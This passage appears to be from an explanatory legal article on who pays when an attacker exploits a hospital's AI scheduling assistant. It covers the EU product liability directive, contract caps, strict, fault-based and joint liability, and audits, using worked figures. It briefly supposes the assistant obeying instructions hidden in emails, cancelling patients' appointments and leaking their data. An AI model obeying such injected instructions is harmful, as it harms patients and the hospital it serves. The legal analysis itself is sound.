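A product liability claim requires proof that a product was defective and caused certain kinds of damage, but not proof of fault. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* reports that the current British rules typically apply to AI only when it is part of a physical product. They probably don't cover the assistant, which is pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rules.

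### The EU's new rules on defective products

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity.

A patient might miss urgent treatment because an attacker made the assistant cancel an appointment. If the patient's health suffers, they could claim against the software firm, and against the model developer if the defect was in the model. A product can be defective because it lacks the security that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. The firm can't reduce what it owes the patient merely because a criminal exploited the defect.

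A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, if a manufacturer learns in March that a new kind of email defeats its filter and still hasn't fixed the filter by September, it can't argue that the filter was good enough at the time of sale.

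The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

These rules would do little to compensate the hospital for its own losses, because only individuals can claim. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. A thief who only reads a patient's emails doesn't destroy or corrupt them, so the patient would normally have to rely on data protection law.

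Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law, and they can make some choices, such as whether to let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Anyone with a claim should therefore check the law of the country concerned as well as the date when the product went on sale. The European Commission withdrew a second proposal, specifically on AI liability, that would have made it easier to prove fault, according to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*.

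### A loss of $10 million

Suppose an attack costs the hospital $10 million: $1 million for the investigation, $4 million for missed appointments and overtime, $2 million for informing and supporting patients, and $3 million for compensating them. The software firm admits that a flaw in its filter was the cause. But the contract limits the firm's liability to one year's fees, or $200,000, so the hospital bears the remaining $9.8 million, 98% of the loss.

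The hospital's list of controls names the firm as accountable for the filter. This obliges the firm to explain what went wrong, but doesn't increase what it owes. The hospital bears the $9.8 million unless a court refuses to enforce the cap, another law makes someone else pay, or the hospital has insurance. English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms, but a hospital group with its own lawyers shouldn't count on that.

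The next table shows the effects of other arrangements if the firm has $1.5 million to spare. It leaves out legal costs and insurance excesses.

| Arrangement | Firm pays | Insurer pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of one year's fees | $0.2 million | Nothing | $9.8 million |
| Cap of five years' fees | $1 million | Nothing | $9 million |
| No cap | $1.5 million, then bankruptcy | Nothing | $8.5 million |
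| No cap, and the firm has $5 million of liability insurance | $1.5 million | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| Cap of one year's fees, and the hospital has $5 million of insurance | $0.2 million | $5 million | $4.8 million |

Removing the liability cap achieves little, because a small firm can't pay $10 million whatever its contract says. Insurance shifts far more of the loss to insurers. The hospital should ask for a higher liability cap for security breaches and for proof that the firm's insurance covers AI failures, and should check whether its own policy covers them too.

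The firm has a fair argument for the cap. If 100 hospitals use its assistant, one flaw in the filter could cost each of them $10 million at once, or $1 billion in total, while the firm's yearly revenue from them is $20 million. Insurers may exclude such simultaneous losses for the same reason. It is therefore cheaper for everyone to keep the loss small, for example by stopping the assistant after 20 cancellations in a day.

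The cap doesn't bind patients, because they never signed the contract. They can sue the firm directly if they have a legal basis for a claim, though most will probably start with the hospital they know.

### Should the developer always pay?

Some people favour strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm from its model however careful it was. The developer would then have a reason to keep improving security as long as the improvements cost less than the harm they prevent. Courts also wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months.

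But the hospital would have less reason to be careful. If receptionists find the limit on cancellations annoying, the hospital loses little by removing it when someone else will pay for the next attack. The law can reduce a careless customer's compensation, but then the parties are arguing about fault again. Even under strict liability, somebody still has to prove that the model, rather than the hospital's settings, caused the breach.

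If developers had to cover any loss from a breach, small deployers would gain the most protection but might lose access to the product. A developer might raise its prices or refuse to sell to a clinic with no security staff. The creators of a free open-weight model might have no revenue to cover the losses.

Under fault-based liability, companies pay only if they were careless. This seems fairer when an attack is so new that no reasonable tester would have tried it. It also encourages both the developer and the hospital to take care. However, a company has little financial reason to exceed the standard a court would expect.

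Proof is a greater problem, because the best evidence is on the developer's servers. Suppose a clinic loses $60,000 and would have to spend $150,000 on lawyers and experts to sue. Even with a 90% chance of winning, the claim is worth only $54,000, so the clinic won't sue unless it can recover most of its legal costs. A developer that knows this has less reason to worry about lawsuits from small customers. Fault-based liability therefore works much better when courts can order companies to hand over their logs and test reports.

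### Joint liability

With joint liability, a victim can claim the full amount from any of the responsible parties, who then divide the cost among themselves. EU data protection law already works this way for organisations that share responsibility for the same harm. This spares the victim from having to work out whether the filter, the model or the permissions failed.

It can be hard on the deployer, however. Suppose the patients claim their $3 million from the hospital, and this time a court assigns 50% of the blame to the software firm, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the model developer. The hospital's share is $0.9 million. It can recover $0.6 million from the developer, but the contract may also limit this kind of claim against the firm to $200,000. The hospital would then bear $2.2 million, more than twice its share. A small clinic could go bankrupt before the others paid anything.

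Joint liability is still the best rule for patients, who chose none of these companies. Between the companies, fault-based liability works better, provided each must disclose its evidence. Lawmakers could protect small deployers by limiting how far a contract can reduce the supplier's final share of the damages, or by requiring suppliers to carry insurance. Neither measure would make the developer pay for harm caused by a hospital's bad settings.

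### Should an audit reduce liability?

The last proposal is to reduce liability for companies that pass an independent audit. An early version of California's SB 813 would have let certified developers use their certification as a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. According to the Transparency Coalition, the enacted law is more modest and asks a state agency to bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for auditors. A developer shouldn't expect legal protection from an audit unless the final text of the law provides it.

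The argument for reducing liability for certified developers is that it would encourage them to invite auditors in before any law requires it. A company that faces a 2% chance each year of having to pay $10 million has an expected cost of $200,000 a year. If certification halved its liability, the certificate would be worth $100,000 a year, enough to pay for a modest audit.

But reduced liability would also reward companies for choosing a lenient auditor, as Scholl warns, and it would take compensation away from victims, who had no say in choosing the auditor. A clinic that suffered a breach would have to prove that the certificate was wrong or that the system had changed since it was certified, and the clinic would have even less access to the evidence than the auditor had.

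Lawmakers who want to reward audits could reduce fines for audited companies and leave victims' compensation unchanged. Companies would still have a reason to commission an audit. The reduction should apply only to the version and controls that the auditor tested, and a company that hid something from the auditor should lose it.

### An audit report as evidence

An audit can affect a claim even without a special rule. Suppose the hospital's acceptance audit warned in May that free-text confirmations could leak patients' data, but the hospital went live without changing them. After a theft in June, the report would show that the hospital knew of the danger. If the hospital had instead switched to fixed templates and retested the assistant, the same report would help show that it had taken reasonable care.

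It is usually a mistake to avoid an audit or keep bad findings out of writing, though some managers may think this is safer. A court can find an organisation negligent for failing to look for weaknesses, and EU law already requires hospitals to test their protections. A written decision to accept a weakness for three months, with the reasons and a temporary limit on what the assistant can do, is much easier to defend than having no record.

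The model developer benefits from disclosure in a similar way. If it warned in its handover report that the model sometimes obeys instructions in long chains of forwarded emails, it can argue that the software firm should have guarded against this. It can't argue this if it knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it. A warning doesn't remove all of the developer's liability, because a developer could otherwise list every conceivable flaw and leave its customers to deal with them.

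The auditor might also be liable for a careless audit, but mainly to the client, and the contract will probably limit the amount. If the hospital relies on a report that the model developer commissioned, it may have no claim against the auditor. The hospital can ask the auditor to confirm in writing that it may rely on the report. Many auditors will refuse or charge for this, because it exposes them to claims from people who never hired them.
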